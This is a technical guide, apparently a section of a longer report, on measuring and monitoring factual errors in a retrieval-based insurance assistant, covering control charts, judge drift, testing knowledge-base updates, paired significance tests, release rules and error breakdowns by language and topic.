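Suppose the insurer's documents match customers' questions less and less well, and the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each week. The flag rate then rises by only 0.075 points a week, far less than its normal variation. An operator who compares each week with the one before may never notice the increase.

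A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over the baseline. The insurer could use

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's flag rate − 8.2),

with rates in percentage points, and raise an alarm when the total passes 1.9. The allowance of 0.2 points above the 8% baseline, about half a standard deviation, stops ordinary variation from building up. The alarm level is about five standard deviations. The table shows the drift without random variation.

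| Week | True error rate | Flag rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 8.15% | 0 |
| 4 | 4.4% | 8.30% | 0.13 |
| 6 | 4.6% | 8.45% | 0.55 |
| 8 | 4.8% | 8.60% | 1.28 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 8.75% | 2.30 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 10, but the flag rate would not cross the three-sigma limit until week 16. The difference is larger for a small, permanent rise. If the error rate went from 4% to 4.5% and stayed there, the CUSUM would take about 11 weeks on average to detect it and the three-sigma limit about 42. The three-sigma chart catches a sudden large jump sooner, so it makes sense to run both. They use the same weekly figures and need no extra labels.

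### When the judge changes

Neither chart can distinguish a worse assistant from a stricter judge. Suppose the judge's supplier releases an update that cuts specificity from 0.95 to 0.93. The judge now wrongly flags 7% of supported answers, and the flag rate becomes

0.80 × 0.04 + 0.07 × 0.96 = 9.9%.

This is above the upper limit, although the assistant's error rate is still 4%. Applying the correction formula with the old specificity makes the problem worse, because it converts the 9.9% into an apparent error rate of 6.6%.

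The insurer can find the cause by having the new judge check answers that the old one has already judged. If it has stored 1,000 answers with their questions and passages, and the old judge flagged 80 of them, the new judge will flag about 99. The answers are identical, so the extra flags must come from the judge. Some verdicts may change by chance, and the insurer can measure how many by running the old judge twice on the same answers, which it has to do before the supplier withdraws that version. Rejudging the same answers every week would also catch an update that the supplier did not announce.

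Rejudging shows that the judge has changed, but not whether it has improved. To check for improvement, the insurer can run the new version on its calibration set, whose human labels are still valid. If the judge now passes 372 of the 400 supported answers instead of 380, its estimated specificity is 0.93, and the corrected error rate returns to 4%.

A judge update can also hide a real rise in errors. If specificity rose to 0.97 in the same week as the error rate rose from 4% to 6%, the flag rate would fall to 7.6% and the chart would appear to show an improvement. The insurer should therefore avoid updating the judge and the assistant together, and compare two periods only on verdicts from the same version of the judge. OpenAI followed a similar rule in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), recomputing earlier models' scores before comparing them because it had changed its implementation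 of a health benchmark.

### What developers publish

Few developers publish error rates for real traffic. OpenAI published some with GPT-5 in 2025, in a chart covering ChatGPT production traffic with web browsing switched on.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% |

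The word "major" makes a large difference to these figures. Responses from gpt-5-thinking had about 7.5 claims each. If 4.5% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but a count that included minor errors could still be several times the published 4.8%.

The evaluation in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 also used prompts representative of real conversations, and the card describes the model as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. *Introducing GPT-5.2* is more positive, reporting that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 at the highest reasoning setting, with search available. It also notes that the models used to detect errors may make mistakes. If a grader caught 80% of responses with errors and wrongly flagged 3% of correct ones,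 a measured error rate of 4.8% would correspond to a true rate of 2.3%.

OpenAI moved to harder tests in 2026. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for an August update to ChatGPT, uses three sets of prompts: conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The larger of the two new models made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. However, the card states that the values "do not reflect production prevalence". It also counts responses with any factual error, whereas the GPT-5.2 card counted only those with major errors, so readers cannot combine the two cards' results into one trend.

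The GPT-6 Astra card from September reports only on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and was less likely to repeat the specific error the user had reported. Testing on known failures is a sensible way to check a fix, but it can exaggerate progress. If the insurer collected 100 wrong answers and asked the same questions again, an unchanged assistant that gets those questions wrong half the time would give only about 50 wrong answers. A fair comparison has to run the old and new versions on the same questions, chosen without looking at which ones the old version got wrong.

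These cards report factuality, but none gives a rate of unsupported answers for an assistant working from a fixed set of documents. GOV.UK Chat is a closer match because it answers only from published government guidance. The Government Digital Service reports that 90% of the assistant's answers are accurate, based on expert review and automated tools. Assessors pass an answer only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of those that fail cover only part of the question. The share of unsupported answers could therefore be well below 10%.

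The assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers given, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. If the figure comes from the latest trial, in which staff reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, sampling error alone would be about 1.6 points. The announcement gives neither a margin of error nor the accuracy of the automated tools. It uses two of the baselines described above, the service's own earlier figure of 76% and consumer AI assistants, which it says scored lower on government questions, though it does not publish their scores.

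Outside testers have been more cautious about the assistant, which launched in May 2026. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested it on tax questions and found it helpful for pointing people to the right page, but thought its accuracy might still be limited, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The 90% figure is an average across all topics, so accuracy on tax questions could easily be lower.

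## Comparing answers before and after a change to the knowledge base

When the insurer raises its late-cancellation fee from £35 to £50, "£35" becomes wrong on the day the new fee takes effect. A program that compares new replies with old ones will report every correct "£50" as a difference, and one that checks replies against stored reference answers will mark it as an error. The insurer therefore has to decide which answers an update should change before it can tell whether the update worked.

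Weekly monitoring would reveal a bad update only after customers had received wrong answers. To catch the problem before release, the insurer can ask the assistant a fixed set of questions with the old documents and again with the new ones.

### Sorting the questions

Suppose the set has 400 questions, and the update raises the fee and deletes the page about refund times. The insurer can sort the questions into three groups.

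| Group | Example question | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should change | What does it cost to cancel after three weeks? | £35 | £50 |
| Should stay | What does it cost to cancel in the first week? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Evidence removed | How long does a refund take? | Two weeks | "I cannot find that in our documents" |

Listing every question for which the old version retrieved the edited page is safer than searching the questions for the word "fee". The search would miss some of the affected questions, such as how much of a £200 payment a customer gets back after three weeks (£165 before the update, £150 after it). Once they have the list, staff can write new expected answers, ideally before they read the new replies, because a plausible but wrong reply could influence what they write.

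If the new fee applies only to policies bought from January, £35 remains correct for older policies, and the set needs questions about both. Models have difficulty with this kind of distinction. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested nine models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules, where an amendment takes effect on a stated date and the earlier rule stays correct for the period before it. The best model averaged 68.5%. No model scored above 26.7% on questions whose prompt included a version of the rule that did not apply.

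Deleting a page doesn't always remove the evidence, so staff should check that no other page contains the answer before they expect the assistant to abstain. If an update adds an answer that the documents used to lack, an assistant that keeps abstaining has failed.

The question set should cover the whole knowledge base, since the insurer could edit any page next. *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that divides each document into sections and writes at most one question from each. It also writes questions that the assistant should decline, some of them drawn from a different document. The insurer would have to draw those from outside its knowledge base, or the assistant might answer them correctly. Across 72,000 test runs, the software found 21,633 failures, 6.6% more than a simpler question generator. A language model labelled the failures, so some are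 probably false alarms.

### Outdated and conflicting documents

An insurer that publishes a new fee page may forget to remove the old one from the search index. The search is then unlikely to rank the new page higher. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to a customer's question.

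*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) measured how often this leads to a wrong answer. The researchers stored the old and new values of facts about software and then asked for the current ones. An ordinary retrieval system gave the old value for 15% to 40% of the questions when it had to answer, and for 5% to 30% when it could abstain. An insurer that counted only wrong fees could therefore miss customers who got no answer even though the new page contains it. Removing each old value from the store before the search reduced the error rate to between 0% and 3%.

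Models often follow an outdated page even when they can answer correctly without it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. For each question that a model answered correctly without documents, they then gave it one outdated document. Llama changed to a wrong answer 30% of the time and Qwen 37%. When the prompt instructed the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Many operators instruct their assistants to rely on the documents, so they should run these tests with their actual prompt.

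Putting a date on each page helps only a little. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the rule changed and one after, and the date alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. If the insurer has to keep the old fee for older policies, it should therefore write the limit into the passage, as in "the £35 fee applies only to policies bought before 1 January".

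New pages can also spoil answers that should stay the same. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini the right evidence for 144 questions about changing facts, and it answered 70.8% correctly. Adding outdated pages lowered accuracy to 64.6%. Mixing in pages on a similar subject that did not fit the question, many of them newer than the right page, lowered it to 55.6%. A test that only adds old pages is too easy, because a model can pass by always choosing the latest page. When the insurer publishes a new travel policy, it should also retest its questions about cancelling car insurance.

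### Separating the update from ordinary variation

A language model may answer the same question differently on two runs. If the insurer asked each question once before the update and once after, it would blame the update for differences that would have occurred anyway. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, correct for this by collecting two replies to each question from each version. Let B₁ and B₂ be the replies before the update and A₁ and A₂ the replies after it, and let same(x, y) be 1 if two replies give the same answer and 0 if they don't. For each question,

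within = ½ × [same(B₁, B₂) + same(A₁, A₂)]

across = ¼ × [same(B₁, A₁) + same(B₁, A₂) + same(B₂, A₁) + same(B₂, A₂)].

Excess answer churn is the average of (within − across) over all questions. It measures how much more the replies differ between versions of the knowledge base than between runs on the same version.

| Replies before | Replies after | Within | Across | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
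| £35, £35 | £50, £50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| £35, £35 | £35, no answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| £35, £20 | £35, £20 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The assistant in the last row is unreliable, but the update did not cause this. The negative score is due to chance in which replies came up, and the same question could score above zero on other runs. Dropping negative scores would therefore inflate the average.

Ning and Li made this comparison using a large index of web pages. They kept the model, the prompt and the number of retrieved passages constant and expanded the index from one part to all seven. A second model compared the replies without information about which version of the index each came from.

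| Questions | Comparison | Disagreement across versions | Disagreement within versions | Excess churn | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 from Natural Questions | Meaning | 21.1% | 10.9% | 10.25 points | −1.5 points |
| 400 from Natural Questions | Exact wording | 81.2% | 74.8% | 6.4 points | −1.5 points |
| 200 from TriviaQA | Meaning | 5.4% | 3.3% | 2.1 points | +1.25 points |

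About half of the 21.1% disagreement in meaning would have occurred without any update. When answers are compared by exact wording, nearly all of the disagreement would have occurred anyway, so a program that reports every reworded reply is of little use.

Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points because gains offset most of the losses. The two replies per question gave 800 before-and-after pairs. The reply stopped matching the reference answer in 46 pairs and started matching it in 34, a net loss of 12. Together, these changes affected 10% of the pairs. In another 155 pairs, the reply changed but did not match the reference answer before or after, so accuracy was unaffected.

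On 40 of the 400 questions, the two replies before the expansion agreed with each other, as did the two after it, but the answer changed. These stable flips account for 10.00 of the 10.25 points of excess churn. Asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system answered "Devastator" twice before the expansion and "Executor" twice after it. Asked who plays Jill Bigelow in a television series, it twice said it did not know before the expansion and twice gave the right name afterward. TriviaQA had 5 stable flips in 200 questions.

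Two matching replies are weak evidence that an answer is stable. If a model picks between two answers at random, the chance that it gives one answer twice before the update and the other twice after it is 1 in 8. With three replies from each version, the chance falls to 1 in 32. Before looking for a cause, the insurer should therefore rerun any question whose answer seems to have flipped.

These results come from two DeepSeek models and one index that grew in a single fixed order. The second model, tested on 100 of the same questions, had excess churn of 8.75 points while its accuracy rose by 3 points. No person checked the judge's comparisons, though a judge from another company matched them on 95.7% of a sample. The system was also poorly suited to these questions, because it was more accurate without retrieved passages (17.6%) than with the full index (15.1%). The insurer can use the method,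 but it should not expect its own updates to produce churn of 10 points.

A perfect fee update would also raise excess churn. If the answers to 40 of the insurer's 400 questions should change, and all 40 switch cleanly from £35 to £50, they add 10 percentage points. The insurer should calculate churn separately for questions whose answers should change and questions whose answers should stay the same. Churn should be close to zero in the second group, and the insurer should investigate any stable flip there. Low churn in the first group would mean that the assistant is still giving the old fee.

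### Metamorphic tests

Before updating a knowledge base, an operator can look for weaknesses by making artificial changes to a copy. A metamorphic test makes a known change to a system's input and checks whether the output responds as it should, without needing to know the right answer. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) applies this idea to retrieval with 11 mutation operators, programs that each make one kind of change.

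| Type of change | Operators |
|---|---|
| Added or damaged text | Off-topic sentences, code fragments, garbled sentences, contradictions, on-topic filler, typing errors |
| Splitting into passages | Merging passages, dividing them, shifting their boundaries |
| Search settings | A different embedding model, a different number of passages |

All 11 can alter the documents or the index before the search. Eight can also alter the passages after the search, which tests the language model separately. That makes 19 altered versions, or mutants, per question. With 300 questions from each of five datasets, Kim and colleagues ran 28,500 mutants.

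For each mutant, a language model first judges whether the evidence for the answer is still intact. If it is, the new reply should mean the same as the old one. If the evidence has changed, for example because a contradiction was added, the new reply should reflect the change. An abstention fails when the evidence is intact and passes when it has changed. The insurer needs a stricter rule, under which an abstention passes only when the evidence has gone or the pages conflict. If its new page clearly gives the fee as £50, "I cannot find the fee" should fail.

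The replies broke these rules in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases on average, depending on the dataset and on whether the change came before or after the search. Contradictions had the highest failure rates, at 11.5% to 27.6%. Changes to how the text was split into passages could also change the answers, even though the text itself stayed the same. When asked about an obstacle that a runner had faced in marathon training, the system correctly answered "a minor ankle sprain", but after the passage boundaries moved, it replied that she had struggled to balance running with a full-time job. The insurer should therefore run its question set after a change to the splitting software, even if nobody has edited a document.

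Kim and colleagues also compared their metamorphic test with Ragas, which scores a single answer against its passages. Their test identified wrong answers with an F1 of 0.927 on RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, and 1.000 on four sets of financial questions. The best Ragas metric reached 0.570.

Kim and colleagues chose questions in a way that favors the metamorphic test. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly at the start and could not answer without the documents. If the original answer is right and the change leaves the evidence intact, an answer that stays the same must also be right, so checking for sameness is almost the same as checking against the answer key. On the financial sets, where each answer is one number, the two checks are equivalent, so the perfect scores were expected. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but argue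 that the filter was necessary, because a change cannot reveal a new fault in an answer that was already wrong.

An assistant will get some of an insurer's questions wrong even before an update. If it gives the same 40 wrong answers afterwards, a metamorphic test that checks for sameness passes all 40. Ragas could catch some of them, because it doesn't depend on the earlier version. Metamorphic tests are therefore a good way to find answers that an update has made worse, but they can't replace measuring the error rate.

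### A paired test for accuracy

Suppose an insurer tests its assistant on the same 400 questions before and after updating the knowledge base, and scores each reply against the correct answer for that version. The assistant answers 360 questions correctly before the update. Afterwards, it gets 20 of those wrong but correctly answers 10 that it had previously missed, for a total of 350. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87.5%, and the insurer wants to know whether chance could explain the drop.

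Both versions answered the same questions, so the two accuracy figures are not independent. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test, which a statistician introduced in 1947 for before-and-after comparisons of this kind. It ignores the 370 questions whose result stayed the same. If the update made no difference to accuracy, each of the other 30 was as likely to turn wrong as to turn right, like a toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10:

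p = 2 × [C(30, 20) + C(30, 21) + … + C(30, 30)] ÷ 2³⁰ = 0.099,

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 30. A result of about 0.10 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the drop could well be chance. If 21 questions had turned wrong and 9 right, p would have been 0.04.

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, so it can detect a change in either direction. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses this version to compare two models. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to know whether a model has become worse. The one-sided test would give the insurer p = 0.049, just below the threshold. Either version is reasonable before a release, but the insurer has to choose one before it sees the results. If it switches to the one-sided test whenever accuracy happens to fall, its false-alarm rate will be higher than the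 threshold.

The update could still be harmful despite the p-value of 0.10, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of 0.2 percentage points to a loss of 5.2. If the update turns 5% of answers wrong and 2.5% right, the insurer would need to ask both versions the same 940 or so questions for an 80% chance of detecting the net loss. If it asked each version different questions, it would need about 2,500 per version.

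Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions whose result is unlikely to flip. They dropped almost half of one large exam set and kept most of the flips. Their advice is for changes to the model, and following it is riskier when the documents change. For example, a question about refund times may give the same result for years, then flip when somebody edits the refund page.

Random variation between runs also causes flips, but it doesn't favor either direction, so the test remains valid. Flips that share a cause are a bigger problem, as they are for control charts. If one badly split page causes 12 of the 20 new errors, the p-value will be too low. Staff should therefore read the 30 flipped replies whatever the p-value. This takes much less time than relabelling all 400 and also shows which flips come from the judge's mistakes.

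Questions whose answers should change need a different check, because the old version's accuracy on them is irrelevant. The insurer can count how many replies give the new fee. Even if all 40 do, the true failure rate on such questions could be as high as 7%.

### How question sets age

A fixed question set becomes less useful if its answers go out of date or the supporting documents disappear. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had happened to 203 questions from a programmers' forum about LangChain, a toolkit for building software with language models. The answers contained 640 key facts. The researchers searched ten collections of code and documentation as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's own collection shrank by 67% between those dates, but the later documents still supported 639 of the 640 facts.

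LangChain's collection supplied 50.9% of the supporting documents in 2024 and 24.8% a year later, as much of the evidence moved to other projects' collections. A test that requires an answer to come from a particular page would fail after a reorganization like this, even if every answer was still right. The insurer should store the facts that a reply must contain and update the list of acceptable pages separately.

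The ranking of 14 search models also stayed similar between the two years, although this depended on the measure. The rank correlation was 0.978 for the share of relevant documents found in the top 50 results, but 0.692 for how many of the key facts the top 20 covered. An operator could probably still use an old question set to identify the better search models, but not to separate two with nearly equal scores.

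The finding that 639 facts kept their support offers limited reassurance. It covers one technical subject, and a language model decided whether a document supported a fact. A document can also support a fact that is no longer true, as with the insurer's old fee page.

Hu, Singh and colleagues found much more ageing in questions about news, sports and other fast-changing subjects. When they reviewed answers that had been counted as errors, they traced some to faults in the reference data. In 76% of these faulty entries, the right answer had changed since it was recorded, and in another 10% the source page no longer supported the recorded answer. An outdated answer key can therefore cause correct answers to be counted as errors.

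The insurer should therefore record when each expected answer took effect and which document it came from. When the fee changes, it should add a new version of the answer and keep the old one so it can still reproduce earlier results. Ahmed and colleagues maintain their collection this way, with fixed releases and a log of changes.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent question set and on a fresh one that reflects how use has changed. The permanent set makes results comparable over time, and the fresh set shows whether they still apply to what customers ask. The insurer could draw 100 new questions from each month's logs and test both versions of the assistant on them.

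### Tracing a change to retrieval or generation

If the assistant still replies "£35" after the update, the search may have missed the new page, or the model may have received it and used something else. Hu, Singh and colleagues developed a procedure to distinguish these causes. It checks whether the search returned the necessary evidence, then reruns the model twice, first with only that evidence and then with the other search results added. Its conclusions agreed closely with those of human reviewers (Cohen's kappa 0.93). The insurer could apply it as follows.

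| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the £50 passage in the search results | It is missing | The index, the splitting or the search |
| Give the model only the £50 passage | It replies "£35" | The model misreads the passage or answers from training |
| Give the model the £50 passage and the other results | It replies "£35" only now | Another passage, such as the old fee page, misleads it |

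The insurer should run all the checks even if the search has failed, because there may be two faults. Fixing the index would not help much if the model did not use the new passage. Hu, Singh and colleagues examined the errors of leading models with web search and found that conflicting evidence was the main problem, ahead of failed searches. An insurer with a small, tidy knowledge base may find that failed searches are the bigger problem.

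If a reply changed when it should have stayed the same, the insurer can also ask the question again using the passages the model received before the update. If the old answer returns on several runs, the new passages caused the change. If the new answer persists, the insurer should check whether its supplier has updated the model.

Knowing which step is faulty doesn't guarantee a fix. When Kim and colleagues tried to repair the faults their tests had found, retrieving five passages instead of one fixed 32.5% of the faults from changes made before the search, and using a stronger language model fixed 32.6% of those from changes made after it. All their repairs combined, including reranking the evidence, fixed 43.1% of the faults overall but only 10.2% of those on RepLiQA.

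### Rules for release and rollback

A regression suite is a set of tests that software teams repeat after every change. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends running one whenever the model, the prompts or the search ranking changes, and after any major update to the documents. The suite should contain the most important tasks and past failures. Replies may be worded differently from earlier ones, but they must not contain new factual errors or answer questions that the assistant used to refuse. Zhou also advises organizations to decide in advance which results will block a release, because otherwise even good tests may not change what they do.

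The insurer's rules for its fee update might look like this.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Any reply gives the old fee to a customer who owes the new one | Stop the release |
| The assistant answers a question whose evidence has gone | Stop until staff find the source of the answer |
| A stable flip on a question that should stay the same | A person reads both replies |
| The loss of accuracy on questions that should stay the same could exceed 3 points | Hold the release and test more questions |

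The last rule uses the upper end of the 95% interval instead of the p-value. If the insurer released every update with a p-value above 0.05, it could pass almost any update by testing only 50 questions, since a small set rarely produces a significant result. In the example with 400 questions, p was 0.10, but the loss could have been as large as 5.2 points, so the update would fail the 3-point limit. That limit is a business decision, and a stricter one requires more questions.

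Some failures should block a release no matter how much the average improves. Abbas and colleagues propose fixed limits for harms that an operator cannot sensibly price, applied to each affected group of users as well as overall. An update that corrected 30 replies about opening hours would still fail if it led the assistant to tell one customer that an uninsured driver was covered.

They also suggest tracking the share of questions whose outcome changes type, for example from an answer to an abstention. If 12 of 400 questions change, the figure is 3%. This measure is easy to calculate and reveals when an assistant has become too cautious, but it misses a switch from "£50" back to "£35" because both are answers.

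When a problem appears after release, an operator would normally roll back to the previous version. That works for a new search model or a new way of splitting documents, but not for the fee update, because with the old index the assistant would give every customer the wrong fee again. The insurer should therefore release document changes separately from software changes. If the new fee page causes errors, the insurer can then keep the page in the index, undo any recent software change, and have the assistant send cancellation questions to staff until its replies are right.

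## Breaking the error rate down by language, topic and user group

An overall error rate can look acceptable while one group of customers gets much worse answers. Suppose 90% of the insurer's questions are in English, where 3% of answers are unsupported, and 10% are in Polish, where 13% are. The overall rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 13%, or 4%. Customers who write in Polish are more than four times as likely to get an unsupported answer as customers who write in English, but a control chart of the overall rate would show nothing unusual.

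### When the mix of questions changes

If the share of Polish questions doubles to 20%, the overall rate rises to 5%, although the assistant is no worse in either language. The overall rate can rise even when the assistant has improved in both languages, as happened in May in this table.

| Month | Share in Polish | English rate | Polish rate | Overall rate | Overall rate at March's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
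| March | 10% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| April | 20% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| May | 20% | 2.8% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 3.7% |

The last column uses reweighting, which applies the baseline month's mix to each later month:

reweighted rate = Σ (group's baseline share × group's current error rate),

summed over the groups. For May, this is 0.9 × 2.8% + 0.1 × 12%, or 3.7%. The reweighted rate shows that the assistant has improved since March. The insurer should still publish the 4.6% as well, because that is the rate its customers experienced.

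Reweighting adjusts only for the groups the insurer records. If Polish speakers also start asking more about refunds and less about opening hours, the insurer needs separate rates for each combination of language and topic, which leaves fewer answers in each group. A language that nobody used in March has no baseline share, so the insurer has to report its error rate separately.

### Differences between languages

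*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tests five open models on 1,000 questions in each of four languages. Each question comes with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer word for word. For three of the models, the table shows the share of answers with at least one flagged word or part of a word.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
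| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito Llama 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The larger models had smaller gaps, but even the largest had about six times as many flagged answers in Icelandic as in English. Some of these flags may be false alarms. The classifier was trained on errors inserted by GPT-5 mini, and Thoresen and Smart warn that it may overestimate hallucination in languages with less training text. They report that it classified about 90% of tokens correctly in both Danish and German, but they give no accuracy figure for Icelandic.

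*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) found no such pattern in longer answers to open-ended questions in 30 languages. Models hallucinated more words in widely used languages because their answers in those languages were longer. When adjusted for length, the hallucination rate seemed unrelated to how much text in the language exists online. Choosing a per-claim or per-answer rate can therefore create or hide a gap between languages, as it can between models.

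In the news audit by 22 public broadcasters, the share of answers with a significant problem also varied widely, from 26% to 67% across 23 sets, one for each combination of broadcaster and language, according to the EBU. With about 120 answers per set, sampling error would usually keep a set within nine points of the 45% average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the range. Each broadcaster's own journalists graded its answers, and some may have been stricter than others. The assistants may also have found some broadcasters' material more easily.

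The EBU's study was not designed to compare languages, according to its report, yet in a press release the EBU (2025) said that the issue "is not tied to language, market or AI assistant". The results show serious problems in every language tested, but they don't show that error rates are equal across languages. The most objective difference is that answers in English were more likely to have at least one source link, which software can check without a journalist's judgment.

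### Documents in another language

An assistant may have to answer a Polish question from an English page. Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, tested this with Arabic and English. They took laws and travel advice that the United Arab Emirates publishes in both languages, kept only one randomly chosen version of each document, and chose the language of each question at random too. These are the results for the laws with one of the two embedding models they tested.

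| Question | Document | Search found the answer | Assistant answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 67% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 68% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 30% |
| English | English | 86% | 68% |

The margins of error are three to five points. English speakers got worse answers on average, even though far more training text is in English. A breakdown by the user's language alone would have shown that English speakers had a problem, but not that it was limited to Arabic documents. With the other embedding model, accuracy fell for both groups, from 68% when the user's language matched the document's to 30% when it differed.

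The search could match a question to a document in the other language, but it ranked passages poorly when both languages were in the same index. When Amiraz and colleagues restricted the search to the language of the right document, it did almost equally well for all four combinations of question and document language. In real use, that language isn't known in advance, so they retrieved the same number of passages from each language, which substantially improved the results. The insurer should therefore record the language of both the question and the retrieved passages.

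### Groups with fewer documents

Even if the insurer has translated only a third of its help pages into Polish, a question in Polish may still be answerable when the search covers every language. In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026), the original source page was often missing from the Wikipedia in the user's language. Searching several Wikipedias raised scores from 38.4 to 43.6 for questions in Arabic and from 57.1 to 58.8 for questions in Spanish.

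In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) found that retrieval can also widen the gaps between topics while raising the average score. They had two small models write short Wikipedia articles from their titles, and titles from the articles, and grouped the subjects by features such as popularity and age. The scores measure how many words the output shares with the original, so they are weak evidence about factual errors. Still, the insurer should check whether its less common policies, which probably have fewer help pages, benefit as much from retrieval as car insurance does.

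An assistant should abstain more often when it has fewer documents, but an error rate that excludes abstentions doesn't show this. Suppose 4% of the answers given in each language are unsupported, but the assistant answers 95% of English questions and only 60% of Polish ones. English speakers then get a supported answer to 91% of their questions, and Polish speakers to 58%. The insurer should publish each group's abstention rate next to its error rate.

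Models also differ in how often they abstain when they lack local knowledge. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local culture that native speakers wrote in 11 languages. In the main test, which did not use retrieval, GPT-5.5 answered 43.2% of questions incorrectly and declined 1.7%, while Claude Opus 4.7 answered 21.7% incorrectly and declined 38.8%. Adding retrieval gave limited and uneven improvements, so it may not close the gap for groups whose questions depend on local knowledge.

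### Topics and types of question

Error rates can differ as much between topics as between languages. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated in 20.1% of answers about European data protection law and 8.3% of answers about civil law. With Llama 3 8B and the same search, the civil-law rate was 45.8%. An operator that changes its model should measure each topic again, since the old pattern may no longer apply.

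The EBU found similar variation between news questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant fault, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and detailed information.

These differences complicate comparisons between groups of customers. If Polish speakers ask more about refunds and English speakers more about opening hours, the assistant's error rates for the two groups will differ even if it handles both languages equally well. The insurer should compare the two languages within each topic, or reweight both to the same mix of topics.

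Small differences between topics may also be due to chance. On *MSQA*, GPT-5.5 scored 60.7% on language and communication and 52.5% on history. With 220 and 261 questions on these topics, the margin of error for the difference is about nine points, slightly more than the difference. *MSQA* ran each question five times, which makes the score for those questions more precise but doesn't add new questions.

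### How users write and describe themselves

Customers who make typing errors may get worse search results. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) reworded questions from four datasets, aiming to preserve their meaning, and ran them through systems with two search models and nine language models. On average, typing errors reduced the retrieval score by 18.5%, translating the question into Afrikaans and back by 19.6%, and extra politeness by only 6.5%. The largest drop was 40.4%, for one search model on search-engine questions reworded informally.

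Retrieval made the assistants more sensitive to wording. On a dataset about people and things of varying fame, answer scores fell by an average of 22.5% with retrieval and 10.8% without it when questions were reworded. The informal questions were also about 14 tokens longer, with additions such as "I'm kinda curious!", so some of the effect may come from the extra words. In a manual check, about 5% of the rewritten questions no longer had the same answer, which would slightly exaggerate the drops.

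Evidence about fluency and personal background comes mainly from models without retrieval. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave the translations to 34 open models. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The requests were for writing tasks such as drafting a message, so the study measures general quality, not factual accuracy.

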